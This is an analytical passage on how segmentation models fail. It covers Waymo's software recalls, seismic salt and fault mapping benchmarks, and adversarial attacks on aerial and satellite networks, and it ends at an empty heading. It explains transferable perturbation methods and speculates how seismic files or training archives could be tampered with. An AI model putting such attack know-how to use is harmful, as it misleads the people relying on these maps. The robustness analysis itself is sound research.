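The US regulator, NHTSA, doubted the fix in Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

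Waymo explains this defect more fully than those of 2026 in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then drove on too early. Waymo had designed them not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, a waiting car sometimes treated itself as blocking the bus and moved off to clear the road. The error was in prediction and priorities, and occurred after the car had already responded to the bus.

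Waymo updated 3,067 vehicles in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's view that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that the Austin school district counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the update, but this cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026 that the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining.

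In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the original cause. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, describes a case where a remote worker in Michigan misidentified a school bus. If the agency finds the remedy inadequate, it could require further software changes, a wider recall or limits on operation.

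Most incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the query opened almost a year later. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, more than three quarters would have come after the fix, even allowing for school holidays. A bare majority could therefore mean that the rate had dropped considerably, although the violations had not stopped.

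Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March 2026, but this is also incomplete evidence that the remedy works. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and schools close for much of the summer. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the update.

### Closed lanes again, and a hidden police officer

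The construction-zone remedy failed before the end of the year. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on a new Waymo filing, eight robotaxis entered freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November after failing to identify them as closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but three more entered a construction zone on 9 November.

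California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed a recall on 19 November, that the final remedy was still unfinished, and that these events caused no collisions or injuries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

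The state could act quickly because it issues permits for driverless operation and can restrict or suspend them, while NHTSA does not issue such permits. The state's order took effect before Waymo filed its federal recall.

A second recall filed that day concerned police hand signals. Tiền Phong reports that in May a car recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the junction was clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its system did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight.

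This was a failure of memory after correct recognition. Three of the four production cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested kept a stop sign in memory after the team hid it. An officer's signal is harder to store because the officer can change it at any moment. But a car that loses sight of the officer can at least keep waiting. Waymo completed a software fix on 6 November.

### Whether adversarial testing would have found these failures

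Testing with pixel-level attacks would probably have missed most of the failures behind these recalls, because changing pixel values by at most 8/255 can't turn an image of a dry road into one of a flooded road. If the test images include floods, such testing can show whether the model still labels the water correctly under attack. In San Antonio, however, the car detected the water and drove on, so the same failure could have happened even if its segmentation model had no robustness gap.

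Waymo traces the school bus defect to a change in how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, so a test of the perception model alone could have given identical results before and after the faulty release. A simulation of a bus that stayed at the kerb with its lights flashing would have been more likely to expose the change.

Adversarial tests are more relevant to the unrecognised signs in Phoenix and perhaps to the smoke. They might have shown that the system's recognition of signs or cones was fragile. But normally trained street-scene networks do badly in almost any such test, so Waymo could not have learned from a poor result that ramp closures in particular were a problem. Weather and scenario tests cover the actual conditions, such as smoke across a junction, a gap between cones or an officer behind passing traffic.

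This conclusion benefits from hindsight, since the right scenario is easy to write after the event. The filings do not describe what the companies tested beforehand. After June, Waymo knew about construction zones and presumably tested its new software on them, yet its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The tests apparently did not cover enough variations of the known scenarios.

The idea behind adversarial testing may be more useful here than pixel attacks. A developer can search a simulator for the combination of conditions that brings the car closest to failure. Ten settings each for cone spacing, traffic, light and speed give 10,000 versions of one lane closure, and a directed search can concentrate on the most dangerous ones. The search can vary only the conditions developers have included, and its results depend on how realistically the simulator reproduces smoke and water.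 But it tests the whole system, including its priorities and memory, in situations that can occur on a road.

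## Salt and fault mapping in seismic images

Geologists use a long calculation to produce images of the rock under the seabed, because the rock cannot be photographed. Even without an attacker, errors in this calculation can cause a segmentation model to make errors, and the model's own errors can feed back into the calculation.

### From echoes to an image

A survey ship tows an air gun and several kilometres of cable fitted with pressure sensors. The air gun sends out bursts of sound, and part of the sound reflects wherever the rock's density or sound speed changes. The sensors record when each echo arrives and how strong it is. In some surveys, the sensors lie on the seabed instead of being towed.

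The recordings contain times, while a driller needs depths. In the simplest case, an echo from directly below has come from a depth of

d = v · t / 2

where t is the time until it returns and v is the average speed of sound on the way. An echo that returns after 2 seconds comes from 2,000 metres if v is 2,000 metres per second, and from 2,500 metres if v is 2,500. The software therefore needs a velocity model, a three-dimensional map of sound speed underground. A process called migration then uses this model to move each echo to the place it came from. The result is a block of amplitudes, which interpreters view as vertical slices: inlines in one direction and crosslines at right angles to them.

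The surveys in *Toward Generalized Models for Machine Learning Assisted Salt Interpretation* use frequencies of up to 35 Hz and are sampled every 20 by 25 metres horizontally and every 10 metres in depth. At 35 Hz, sound has a wavelength of about 130 metres in salt, so the boundary of a salt body is blurred over a greater distance than the sample spacing.

### Why the salt outline matters

Rock salt flows under pressure and rises through younger layers as domes and sheets. Sound crosses it at about 4,500 metres per second, often much faster than it crosses the sediment around it. Konuk and Shragge name the Gulf of Mexico, Angola and Brazil as regions where salt plays a major part in where oil collects. To image the rock beneath the salt, a company has to know where the salt begins and ends. A common way to build the velocity model is in stages:

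1. Migrate the data as if there were only sediment (a sediment flood), and mark the top of the salt on the resulting image.
2. Fill everything below that line with the speed of salt (a salt flood), migrate again, and mark the base of the salt.
3. Restore sediment speeds below the base, then migrate once more to image the deeper layers.

In the first two stages, the interpreter or network has to outline salt on an image made with a velocity model known to be wrong. Konuk and Shragge describe the work as labour-intensive and prone to human error.

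Suppose that the salt really extends from 2,000 to 4,000 metres, with a sand layer at 6,000 metres that the company wants to drill. Sound travels at 3,000 metres per second in the sediment between them. A network marks the base of the salt 300 metres too deep. The echo from the sand still arrives at the same time, so the software has to fit the same travel time into the wrong model:

| | True | With the wrong outline |
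|---|---|---|
| Salt | 2,000 to 4,000 m | 2,000 to 4,300 m |
| One-way time in the salt | 0.444 s | 0.511 s |
| One-way time left for the sediment below | 0.667 s | 0.600 s |
| Thickness of that sediment | 2,000 m | 1,800 m |
| Depth of the sand | 6,000 m | 6,100 m |

The drill would reach the sand 100 metres earlier than planned. If the sand holds fluid at high pressure, the crew may not yet have made the drilling mud heavy enough to hold it back.

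A wrong slope can also move the target sideways, because sound bends as it leaves the salt. If the base of the salt dips at 20 degrees, a vertical ray leaves it about 7 degrees off vertical. If the network outlines the base as flat, the modelled ray goes straight down, and after 2,000 metres the two paths are about 240 metres apart. Real migration combines many rays, so the actual shift could be larger or smaller, but 240 metres is enough to miss a narrow reservoir.

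The image with misplaced reflections is then used for fault mapping. Reflections that should line up may look broken, and a network can mistake the break for a fault. A real fault may also blur until it disappears. Geologists can catch such errors by comparing the image with nearby wells, where there are any. The studies of salt networks described here compare outlines or images but do not trace errors through to a well, so they do not show how often errors persist to that stage.

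### Networks that outline salt

In *SaltSeg* (2019), Sen, Kainkaryam and colleagues described a network that the seismic data company TGS uses to outline salt on sediment-flood and salt-flood images. They trained it on older surveys in the Gulf of Mexico and tested it on new, non-overlapping ones, which is the right test. They claim human-level accuracy, but they support the claim with pictures and give no score for either the network or a human interpreter.

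SaltSeg has a second branch that reconstructs the input image from the same internal features the network uses for segmentation. Sen and colleagues suggest comparing the two images, since a poor reconstruction means that the training has gone wrong. This check resembles the attack detectors for street scenes and has a similar weakness, because a network can reconstruct an image accurately and still put the salt boundary in the wrong place.

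In a January talk for the Gulf Coast section of the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE-GCS, 2019), Kainkaryam discussed why such networks were hard to use in production. According to the abstract, their accuracy "drops significantly" on surveys outside their training data. To counter this, he altered the training labels, either by randomly switching some between salt and sediment or by smoothing them, which discourages the network from becoming too confident about its training images. He reported much better results on new Gulf of Mexico data.

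Networks can also do the third stage, removing surplus salt. Alali and Alkhalifah (2022), in *Learning to unflood the salt*, started from a salt-flooded model of an old Gulf of Mexico survey and refined it with full waveform inversion, which adjusts the velocity model until simulated recordings match the real ones. Their network then removed the surplus salt. The result resembled the existing hand-made model except at the edges of the salt, which is where an error does the damage in the example above. However, the hand-made model could be the one that is wrong there.

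In *When the data grows faster than the day*, Gajula, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) describe a model that TGS trained on data from the Gulf of Mexico and Brazil and applied in Angola. They call its generalisation state-of-the-art, but they work for TGS, which sells the data, so an independent test would carry more weight.

### Do new surveys resemble adversarial images?

One possible explanation for the drop on new surveys is that their images lie close to adversarial points of a network trained on older surveys. An adversarial point is an image from an old survey with a small change that makes the network mislabel it. If so, a developer can find where the network will fail on the next survey without any data from it, and adversarial training on the old surveys should help on the new one.

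The hypothesis matters well beyond salt because it would justify adversarial testing of models that no one is expected to attack. It is plausible because a different air gun, cable length or filter slightly changes every value in the image, and a slight change is enough to switch the label where the network's scores for salt and sediment are almost equal. AlRegib (2023) gives some indirect support. It tracks which reflections a seismic network "forgets" during training, or labels correctly at one point and wrongly later, and links them to the network's decision boundary.

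However, better accuracy on a new survey after adversarial training would not prove the hypothesis. Such training also makes a network less confident in general, and Kainkaryam reported a large improvement from altered labels without adversarial images. A direct test would measure whether images from the new survey are closer to the adversarial points than to points produced by random changes of the same size. It would also compare adversarial training with training on ordinary noise and on altered labels, using the same surveys. Researchers have had contrary results on aerial images, and in the street-scene benchmark by Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues, resistance to local noise did not accompany resistance to local attacks.

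### Three fault datasets and eight networks

The evidence on new surveys is much more detailed for faults, the fractures along which blocks of rock have moved. Faults can carry fluid or block it, and they can be a hazard to drilling. Quesada, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-scale Benchmark on Geological Fault Delineation Models*, tested eight network designs in more than 200 combinations of network and training data. They used three datasets:

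- FaultSeg3D consists of 220 small synthetic blocks, for which the correct faults are known exactly.
- CRACKS consists of 400 slices from the F3 survey off the Netherlands, with fault labels by an expert and by 32 other interpreters.
- Thebe consists of 1,803 labelled slices from a gas field off north-western Australia, of which the team used 500.

They trained each network on one set of labels, retrained it on another (fine-tuning) and tested it on all three datasets. In further experiments they trained one network, a U-Net, on several datasets at once. Their main score is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of correctly marked fault pixels divided by the total number of fault pixels in the prediction and the label map. Dice is always at least as high as IoU, and a Dice of 0.333 equals an IoU of 0.2. These are the Dice scores of the U-Net:

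| Training | Tested on FaultSeg3D | Tested on CRACKS | Tested on Thebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaultSeg3D | 0.417 | 0.160 | 0.042 |
| CRACKS | 0.012 | 0.333 | 0.001 |
| Thebe | 0.111 | 0.020 | 0.182 |
| FaultSeg3D, then CRACKS | 0.083 | 0.375 | 0.019 |
| FaultSeg3D, then Thebe | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.158 |
| CRACKS, then FaultSeg3D | 0.667 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| CRACKS, then Thebe | 0.099 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
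| Thebe, then CRACKS | 0.019 | 0.317 | 0.019 |
| Thebe, then FaultSeg3D | 0.526 | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| FaultSeg3D and CRACKS together | 0.662 | 0.333 | 0.001 |

The network trained on CRACKS scores 0.333 on that dataset and almost zero on Thebe. Both are real, unperturbed surveys with expert labels, yet the loss appears as complete as any that a PGD attack causes in a street-scene model.

Fine-tuning makes the network usable on the new data but usually makes it much worse on the old data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Quesada and colleagues report losses of up to 75%, but some of their U-Net results show larger ones. For example, the U-Net's score on CRACKS falls by 92%, from 0.333 to 0.028, after fine-tuning on FaultSeg3D. In five of the six fine-tuned cases above, the U-Net scores more than 75% lower on its first dataset than a network trained only on that dataset. This may not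 matter to a company that has finished with the old survey, but a company that uses one model for all its surveys could ruin its performance on earlier ones by fine-tuning it on a new one. Training on both datasets together avoided the problem for FaultSeg3D and CRACKS.

Quesada and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to differences between the datasets. They consider FaultSeg3D and CRACKS similar and Thebe an outlier, partly because its amplitudes vary much less (a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for the other two). This explains why training on another dataset first helps with FaultSeg3D and CRACKS but not with Thebe. It does not explain the forgetting, because the U-Net trained first on CRACKS forgot far more after training on the supposedly similar FaultSeg3D than after training on Thebe.

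Quesada and colleagues also tried two domain adaptation methods, which aim to reduce the difference between datasets. On Thebe, the better method raised the score of a network trained on FaultSeg3D to 0.319, compared with 0.158 for fine-tuning. On CRACKS, both methods did much worse than fine-tuning. They conclude that adaptation suits large differences between datasets and fine-tuning suits small ones. However, the comparison may mix two networks, because they say they applied adaptation to a small U-Net, but the fine-tuning scores match those of the larger one in the table.

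### What the models copy from their labels

A fault model also learns what faults usually look like in its training data, and it then draws similar ones elsewhere. Quesada and colleagues took networks trained on Thebe, whose faults are long and continuous, fine-tuned them on the other datasets and tested them on Thebe again:

| Training | Total fault length, relative to the labels | Number of segments, relative to the labels | Similarity of direction |
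|---|---|---|---|
| Thebe only | 1.65 | 3.3 | 0.91 |
| Thebe, then CRACKS | 0.56 | 4.0 | 0.76 |
| Thebe, then FaultSeg3D | 0.70 | 5.0 | 0.66 |

After training on the shorter faults of the other two datasets, the networks underestimate fault length on Thebe. If a real fault crosses the seal above a carbon dioxide store, a model that cuts it short could hide a leak path. The number of segments follows the training data less closely than length does. Faults in FaultSeg3D have the fewest segments of the three datasets, yet networks fine-tuned on it broke the Thebe faults into the most pieces.

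The network design also affects the shape of the predicted faults. Whatever the training data, DeepLab tends to produce stair-stepped faults, SegFormer produces thick blobs, and U-Net++ breaks faults into fragments.

Low Dice scores partly reflect how thin the target is. If a label is a line three pixels wide and the model draws the same line two pixels to one side, Dice is only 0.33. At the 25-metre spacing of the F3 survey, that is a horizontal error of 50 metres, which might be acceptable for a regional map but not for the path of a well. Predictions with similar Dice scores can also differ greatly in their distance from the labels. Quesada and colleagues show two predictions with Dice scores of 0.134 and 0.133, but one is on average 72.5 pixels from the labels and the other 29.

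The labels are also incomplete. ML4Seismic (2023), a research programme at Georgia Tech, reports that interpreters overlook some faults because of how visual attention works, and that networks trained on their labels do poorly on the missed faults. If such a network finds a fault that the expert missed, the detection counts as an error. An adversarial test would have the same difficulty, because the tester must know the correct label before calling a changed label a failure.

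### Foundation models for seismic images

Since labels are scarce, several groups now train large general-purpose networks, called foundation models, on unlabelled seismic data and then add a small output layer for each task. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Seismic Foundation Model for Dense Feature Extraction*, present SeisDFE, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 5.34 million images from more than 500 surveys. They compared it with DINOv3, a model of the same size for ordinary photographs and SeisDFE's own starting point. These are the mIoU scores:

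| Task | SeisDFE | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt, 5 labelled images | 72% | 60% |
| Salt, 3,000 labelled images | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Rock types in the F3 survey, 2 labelled slices | 82% | 70% |
| Faults, 1,081 labelled images | 73.7% | 75.6% |

Seismic training helps with large bodies such as salt but not with thin faults, where the model trained on photographs is slightly better. The savings in labels are large. However, the labelled examples in all these tests come from the same dataset as the test images, so the tests do not measure the drop in performance that Quesada and colleagues found when a trained model was applied to a new survey. Guo and colleagues applied models trained on synthetic data to real surveys, but without full labels they could compare the results only by eye.

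In *The NCS-Model*, Ordoñez, Forgaard and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 829 blocks of data from the Norwegian continental shelf and published its parameters. Their best version processes four slices through the same spot together. Guo and colleagues compared SeisDFE only with the single-slice version, so it is unclear which group's model is better.

Neither group's tests include adversarial attacks. More training data may reduce errors on unfamiliar surveys, but the street-scene results give no reason to expect it to close the robustness gap as well.

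### How little is known about attacks

Several teams have attacked the same published networks on Cityscapes at stated budgets and corrected one another's figures. No one appears to have done this for seismic models. Without such tests, nobody can state the robustness gap of a salt or fault model at any budget.

Related work touches on this gap but does not fill it. *Deep Learning Seismic Substructure Detection using the Frozen Gaussian Approximation* (2018) notes that small perturbations can change a network's output, but the change it tests is a different simulator, which lowered accuracy from 96.97% to 94.29%. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020) examines adversarial noise in networks that reconstruct images from measurements, though not seismic ones. It counts more than 2,500 publications on adversarial examples in general and only a few on such networks. It also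 argues that a fair test must attack a conventional method too. The same applies to salt mapping, because replacing the network would not help if a small change to the data also misled an interpreter or a standard inversion.

The perturbation budgets used for street scenes can at least be converted to seismic amplitudes. Guo and colleagues cut off amplitudes beyond three standard deviations and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is probably no more than the noise in many older surveys. A perturbation of that size could pass for noise in a seismic image, though it may be just visible in a clean photograph.

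### Who could tamper with seismic data, and why

An attacker cannot place a misleading poster underground as they could beside a road, so they would have to change the files. The following motives are possibilities, not reported cases. A company selling a licence might want a buyer's model to predict a larger oil trap, or to miss the fault through which the oil escaped. The operator of a carbon dioxide store might want to hide signs of a leak from a regulator. A rival or a hostile state might want to corrupt a shared archive. Convincing fakes are becoming easier to make. *High-Fidelity Seismic Image Generation From Limited Data Sets using Generative Adversarial Networks* describes a network that generates seismic slices after training on 3,149 images of Sleipner, a Norwegian carbon dioxide storage site.

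An attacker would have more reason to make a change invisible here than in a car, because specialists study the images for weeks. But an invisible change would fool only the network. A geologist looking at the same slice would still see the fault, and the disagreement could expose the change. If a seller had perturbed the finished image, a buyer who obtained the original recordings and migrated them again would probably weaken the perturbation. A dishonest seller would do better to choose flattering processing or leave out an unfavorable survey, which can mislead both people and networks.

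Shared models make digital attacks easier. In the SegTrans experiments on street scenes, perturbations transferred best between networks with the same backbone. If many companies add their own output layers to one public seismic model and leave the rest unchanged, an attacker can download most of each company's model.

An attacker could also tamper with the training data. Ordoñez and colleagues took their data from DISKOS, Norway's national petroleum archive, where free-text notes describe how each block was processed. They filtered these notes automatically, then looked at one central inline and one central crossline per block. This is a sensible way to remove noisy data, but it would miss tampering elsewhere in the block. One altered block among 829 may have little influence on the finished model, but a block from a sparsely surveyed area could have more because the team sampled those blocks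 more often.

### Noise and processing

Ordinary data defects are a much more realistic threat than any of these attackers, because every survey has some. The archive that Ordoñez and colleagues used includes blocks with missing frequencies, stripes left by the ship's track pattern, and multiples, which are echoes that have bounced more than once. A multiple forms a continuous line that can look like a real layer, so it may do more harm than random noise of the same strength.

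A network's tolerance for noise can be narrow. *InversionNet3D* (2021) tests a network trained on noise-free simulations to estimate sound speeds directly from recordings. Its performance stayed competitive until the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 20 decibels, where the noise is a tenth as strong as the signal. The team also removed low frequencies, which real surveys often fail to record, and considered the results reasonable for a network that had not been trained on such degraded data.

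Two contractors can produce different images from the same recordings by choosing different velocity models, filters and amplitude scales, and each can defend its choices. The low contrast of the Thebe data may be one reason why models fail to transfer to and from it, and Quesada and colleagues suggest that a different normalisation could help. A developer could search the range of defensible processing choices, much as an attacker searches pixel values, for the combination of filter, scaling and velocity model that moves the salt outline furthest. Each new velocity model requires another migration, so the search would be slow, but a company with months before it drills could run at least a few dozen. If the base of the salt stays within 20 metres across all of them, planners can use that as a margin, but if it moves by 300 metres, they know to check it before choosing where to drill.

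## Aerial, satellite and terrain images

Images of the surface are used to make landslide maps, land-cover maps and the terrain maps that off-road vehicles and Mars rovers use to choose a route. Most of these images are ordinary photographs, unlike seismic images, so a person can often check the model's labels by looking at the photograph or visiting the site. But roofs, soils and vegetation differ from place to place, so a segmentation model that works in one region may fail in another, much as fault models do on a new survey. Researchers have also used aerial photographs to test directly whether adversarial training helps models work in new regions.

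### Mapping landslides after an earthquake

On 2 April 2024 a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Hualien on Taiwan's east coast. In *AI-driven rapid landslide mapping following the 2024 Hualien earthquake in Taiwan*, Nava, Novellino and colleagues (2025) outlined 7,090 landslides covering 75 square kilometres. Their main model, a transformer, was trained on the dataset in *A globally distributed dataset of coseismic landslide mapping* (Fang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which covers about 50,000 landslides caused by nine earthquakes. They then fine-tuned it on 814 landslides they had outlined by hand in the affected part of Taiwan. Images taken after the earthquake also show older scars, so they ran the model on earlier images too and subtracted the result.

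Mapping took about three hours once the images had arrived. But cloud covered the area for around 15 days, and the images used for the detailed map date from 17 and 29 April. Radar works through cloud, and a second network found likely landslides in radar images within about 20 minutes. However, the first radar image came on 8 April, and this network only drew boxes around landslides. A rescue team would therefore have waited six days for a rough map and more than two weeks for outlines.

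Emergency responders can use such a map to find blocked roads and cut-off settlements, and planners can use it later to revise hazard zones and warning thresholds. Nava and colleagues do not describe any specific decision based on their map. In AIhub's *Using AI to speed up landslide detection* (2025), Nava calls trust in the results "crucial" and hopes to add displays that help users understand the model's output.

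The Hualien map has no IoU because there was no reference map to compare it with. The team inspected images from before and after the earthquake and corrected some outlines. They also checked the distribution of landslide sizes. After an earthquake, the number of landslides of area A usually falls roughly as A^(−β), with β between 2 and 3. The Hualien map gave β = 2.0, close to the 2.04 to 2.15 from three earlier earthquakes. This check could reveal large numbers of tiny false detections, but it would miss errors in location if the sizes were right.

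A later manual inventory contains only 1,243 landslides. Their most common size is about 2,345 square metres, compared with 343 square metres (38 pixels) in the model's map. The people who made the manual inventory probably missed small landslides because of cloud and coarse images. But the model also splits some landslides into several pieces, so its higher count does not show that its map is more accurate.

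### How accurate the outlines are

Labelled benchmarks give a clearer idea of accuracy. Landslide4Sense contains 3,799 small satellite images with 10-metre pixels. *TerraFM* (2025), a general model for satellite data, reaches an mIoU of 70.8% on it, but an IoU of only 43.1% for landslides. With two classes, the IoU for everything else must be 98.5%, so the mean mostly reflects how easy it is to recognise ground that has not moved. If the model misses as many landslide pixels as it wrongly adds, an IoU of 43.1% means it finds 60% of the landslide area and 40% of what it marks is wrong.

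The score also depends heavily on the images. *RMAU-NET* (2025) reports that one network design reached an mIoU of 63.7% on Landslide4Sense and 76.9% on a dataset from Nepal. The pixels a model misses may be the important ones. *LandslideFM* (2026) shows an example in which competing methods miss much of a landslide above a residential area. Its developers chose the image to show their model's advantage, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

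Local labels would help, but *Clay-CNN Hybrids* (2026) points out that labelled examples of a new disaster are unavailable when they are most needed. *A Benchmark Study of Segmentation Models and Adaptation Strategies for Landslide Detection* (2026) leaves better generalisation across regions to future work. A training method that made models more reliable in unfamiliar regions without local labels would therefore be valuable.

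### Does adversarial training help in a new place?

In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) tested whether adversarial training could serve as a demanding form of data augmentation, which adds altered images to the training data, and so prepare a model for variation other than adversarial changes. They did not expect anyone to attack most remote-sensing models, since land-cover mapping is neither urgent nor safety-critical.

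Researchers trained a U-Net to outline roofs in aerial photographs from the AIRS dataset, then tested it on other AIRS images and on photographs of Vaihingen, Germany. One version had normal training, one had adversarial training, and one had normal training with two additional datasets. The attack was FGSM with a single step of 2/255. The table gives IoU for roofs, and its last two rows are derived from the others.

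| | Normal training | Adversarial training | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS, clean | 74% | 72% | 85% |
| AIRS, attacked | 63% | 68% | 77% |
| Vaihingen, clean | 58% | 62% | 80% |
| Vaihingen, attacked | 44% | 54% | 69% |
| Average loss under attack | 12.5 points | 6 points | 9.5 points |
| Loss from AIRS to Vaihingen | 16 points | 10 points | 5 points |

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves only adversarial robustness, that extra data improves only geographic robustness, and that the two kinds of robustness are uncorrelated. Their figures do not support this. From AIRS to Vaihingen, the adversarially trained network lost 10 points and the normal one lost 16, so the adversarially trained network scored 4 points higher in Vaihingen despite scoring 2 points lower on AIRS. Under attack, the network trained with extra data lost fewer points than the normal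 one and scored highest in both places. In Vaihingen it kept 86% of its clean score under attack, almost the same share as the adversarially trained network.

The table is too small to establish the opposite conclusion either. It contains one network of each kind and one pair of places, with no repeated training runs, so a difference of 4 points could be due to chance. The correlation between the two kinds of loss across the three networks is about 0.5, but with only three data points this is almost no evidence of a relationship.

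The Vaihingen images show a different place from the AIRS images and were also taken in infrared, red and green light instead of ordinary colour. The team converted all the images to grey, but plants reflect infrared strongly, so trees and lawns probably still looked unusually bright in the Vaihingen images. Adversarial training may have helped the network cope with this change in brightness rather than with unfamiliar roofs.

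The attack was also weak, and the defended network had trained against it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) tested other satellite and aerial models with the same budget of 2/255. One step of FGSM cut their main score by 47% to 60%, while ten steps of PGD cut it by 85% to 90%. A stronger attack might have left both roof networks with very low scores. If so, the experiment compared geographic robustness with resistance to one weak attack.

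Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues ran a second experiment, on object detectors, that fits their conclusion better. Across three datasets and two backbones, extra data raised the score on clean images by 2 to 18 points but changed the score on attacked images by no more than 2. A defence that penalises the network's sensitivity to small changes raised the score on attacked images in five of six cases, by up to 19 points, and usually had little effect on clean images. However, the team tested each detector on the dataset it had trained on, because the detectors did too badly on other datasets. The results therefore concern overfitting and don't show whether either method helps in a new place.

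Their practical advice is more convincing than their claim about correlation. A network trained on Vaihingen itself scored 80%, 22 points above the normal AIRS network. Adversarial training closed only 4 points of that gap, so a developer who can get more labelled images should do that first. After an earthquake there may be none, and even a 4-point gain would be useful if other teams could reproduce it.

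### Why salt and roofs may differ

If images from a new seismic survey resemble adversarial versions of old ones, adversarial training should also help with the new survey. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues' conclusion counts against this idea, though their figures weakly support it. But their case differs enough from the seismic one that adversarial training could work well in one and badly in the other.

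New survey equipment may alter a seismic image only slightly, but a new town has roofs of other shapes and materials, and changing pixels by 2/255 cannot turn one kind of roof into another. The tasks also differ, since a network that maps salt must locate the boundaries of a few large bodies, while one that maps roofs must find many small objects. The study designs are hard to compare as well, because Kainkaryam's 2019 gain on new surveys came from altered labels, not adversarial images. A fair comparison would use the same training method and attack on both kinds of image and test on several new surveys and several new towns.

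### Attacks that carry over between networks

In *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, Xu and Ghamisi (2022) published UAE-RS, a benchmark of images already perturbed to fool models the attacker has not seen. "Universal" here means that each perturbed image should fool many networks, not that one perturbation works on many images.

The first layers of different networks tend to extract similar features, and Xu and Ghamisi's attack exploits this. It blends ten training images into one, then perturbs the target image until its first-layer features resemble those of the blend. A small second term raises the ordinary cross-entropy. SegNet mislabelled 72% of pixels in Vaihingen images perturbed using another network, FCN-8s, including pixels it would have mislabelled without the attack. With the cross-entropy term alone, it mislabelled 25%.

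The segmentation part of UAE-RS contains five aerial images of Vaihingen and five satellite images of Zurich, all perturbed using FCN-8s. Xu and Ghamisi tested 14 networks on them and reported the mean F1 score, which is the Dice coefficient averaged over classes. These are six of the networks:

| Network | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, attacked | Zurich, clean | Zurich, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
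| FCN-8s (source of the attack) | 82.2% | 22.0% | 79.9% | 40.5% |
| SegNet | 78.7% | 17.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% |
| U-Net | 83.6% | 16.1% | 80.8% | 56.6% |
| DeepLab-v3+ | 84.4% | 14.6% | 82.5% | 62.6% |
| PSPNet | 83.1% | 21.4% | 77.6% | 65.4% |
| ContextNet | 81.2% | 47.8% | 77.9% | 63.7% |

On Vaihingen, several networks did worse than the one used to build the attack. Losses across all 14 networks ranged from 33 to 70 points on Vaihingen and from 12 to 40 on Zurich. Xu and Ghamisi suggest that networks that use context from the whole image, such as ContextNet, resist attacks better. The evidence for this is weak, because PSPNet also uses such context and lost 62 points on Vaihingen.

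The attack took five steps of size 1, but the size of the perturbation is unclear because Xu and Ghamisi do not give the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 255, none moved by more than five levels. They also suggest future work on whether adversarial examples might help models adapt to new places, an idea Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues had argued against a year earlier.

Yu and colleagues, who include both creators of UAE-RS, later found much weaker transfer. Their models compare two images of the same place and label what each changed area was before and after. Landslide mappers need something close to this, and Nava and colleagues recommend building the comparison into a single model instead of subtracting two maps. Ten steps of PGD at 2/255 reduced six networks' average scores from 62–76% to 8–11%. On a different network, the same perturbed images reduced the score by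 an average of only 4.4% of its clean value. The largest reduction was 27%, between two networks with the same backbone, a pattern that also appears in street scenes.

The two results are compatible because Xu and Ghamisi designed their attack to transfer, whereas Yu and colleagues used ordinary PGD. Yu and colleagues warn against treating weak transfer as security.

A user might not notice the errors in an attacked change map. The networks still found many of the changed areas, though their score for locating change fell from 71%–81% to 52%–61%. But they usually gave the wrong land cover. A map might correctly show that a slope had changed but label the newly bare ground as something else. Altering only the earlier image removed 60% to 73% of the overall score. Earlier images often come from archives, where an attacker would have more time to tamper with them than with a picture taken hours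 after a disaster.

None of the four datasets in that study is a landslide dataset, and no attack on a landslide or Mars terrain segmentation model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues argue that a physical attack on an overhead image would require very large changes on the ground. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a digital attack on remote sensing image classifiers that shapes the perturbation to look like fog. The attacker still has to edit the image file, because nobody can arrange real fog in a chosen pattern, but an analyst might mistake the result for weather.

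### Terrain in front of a vehicle

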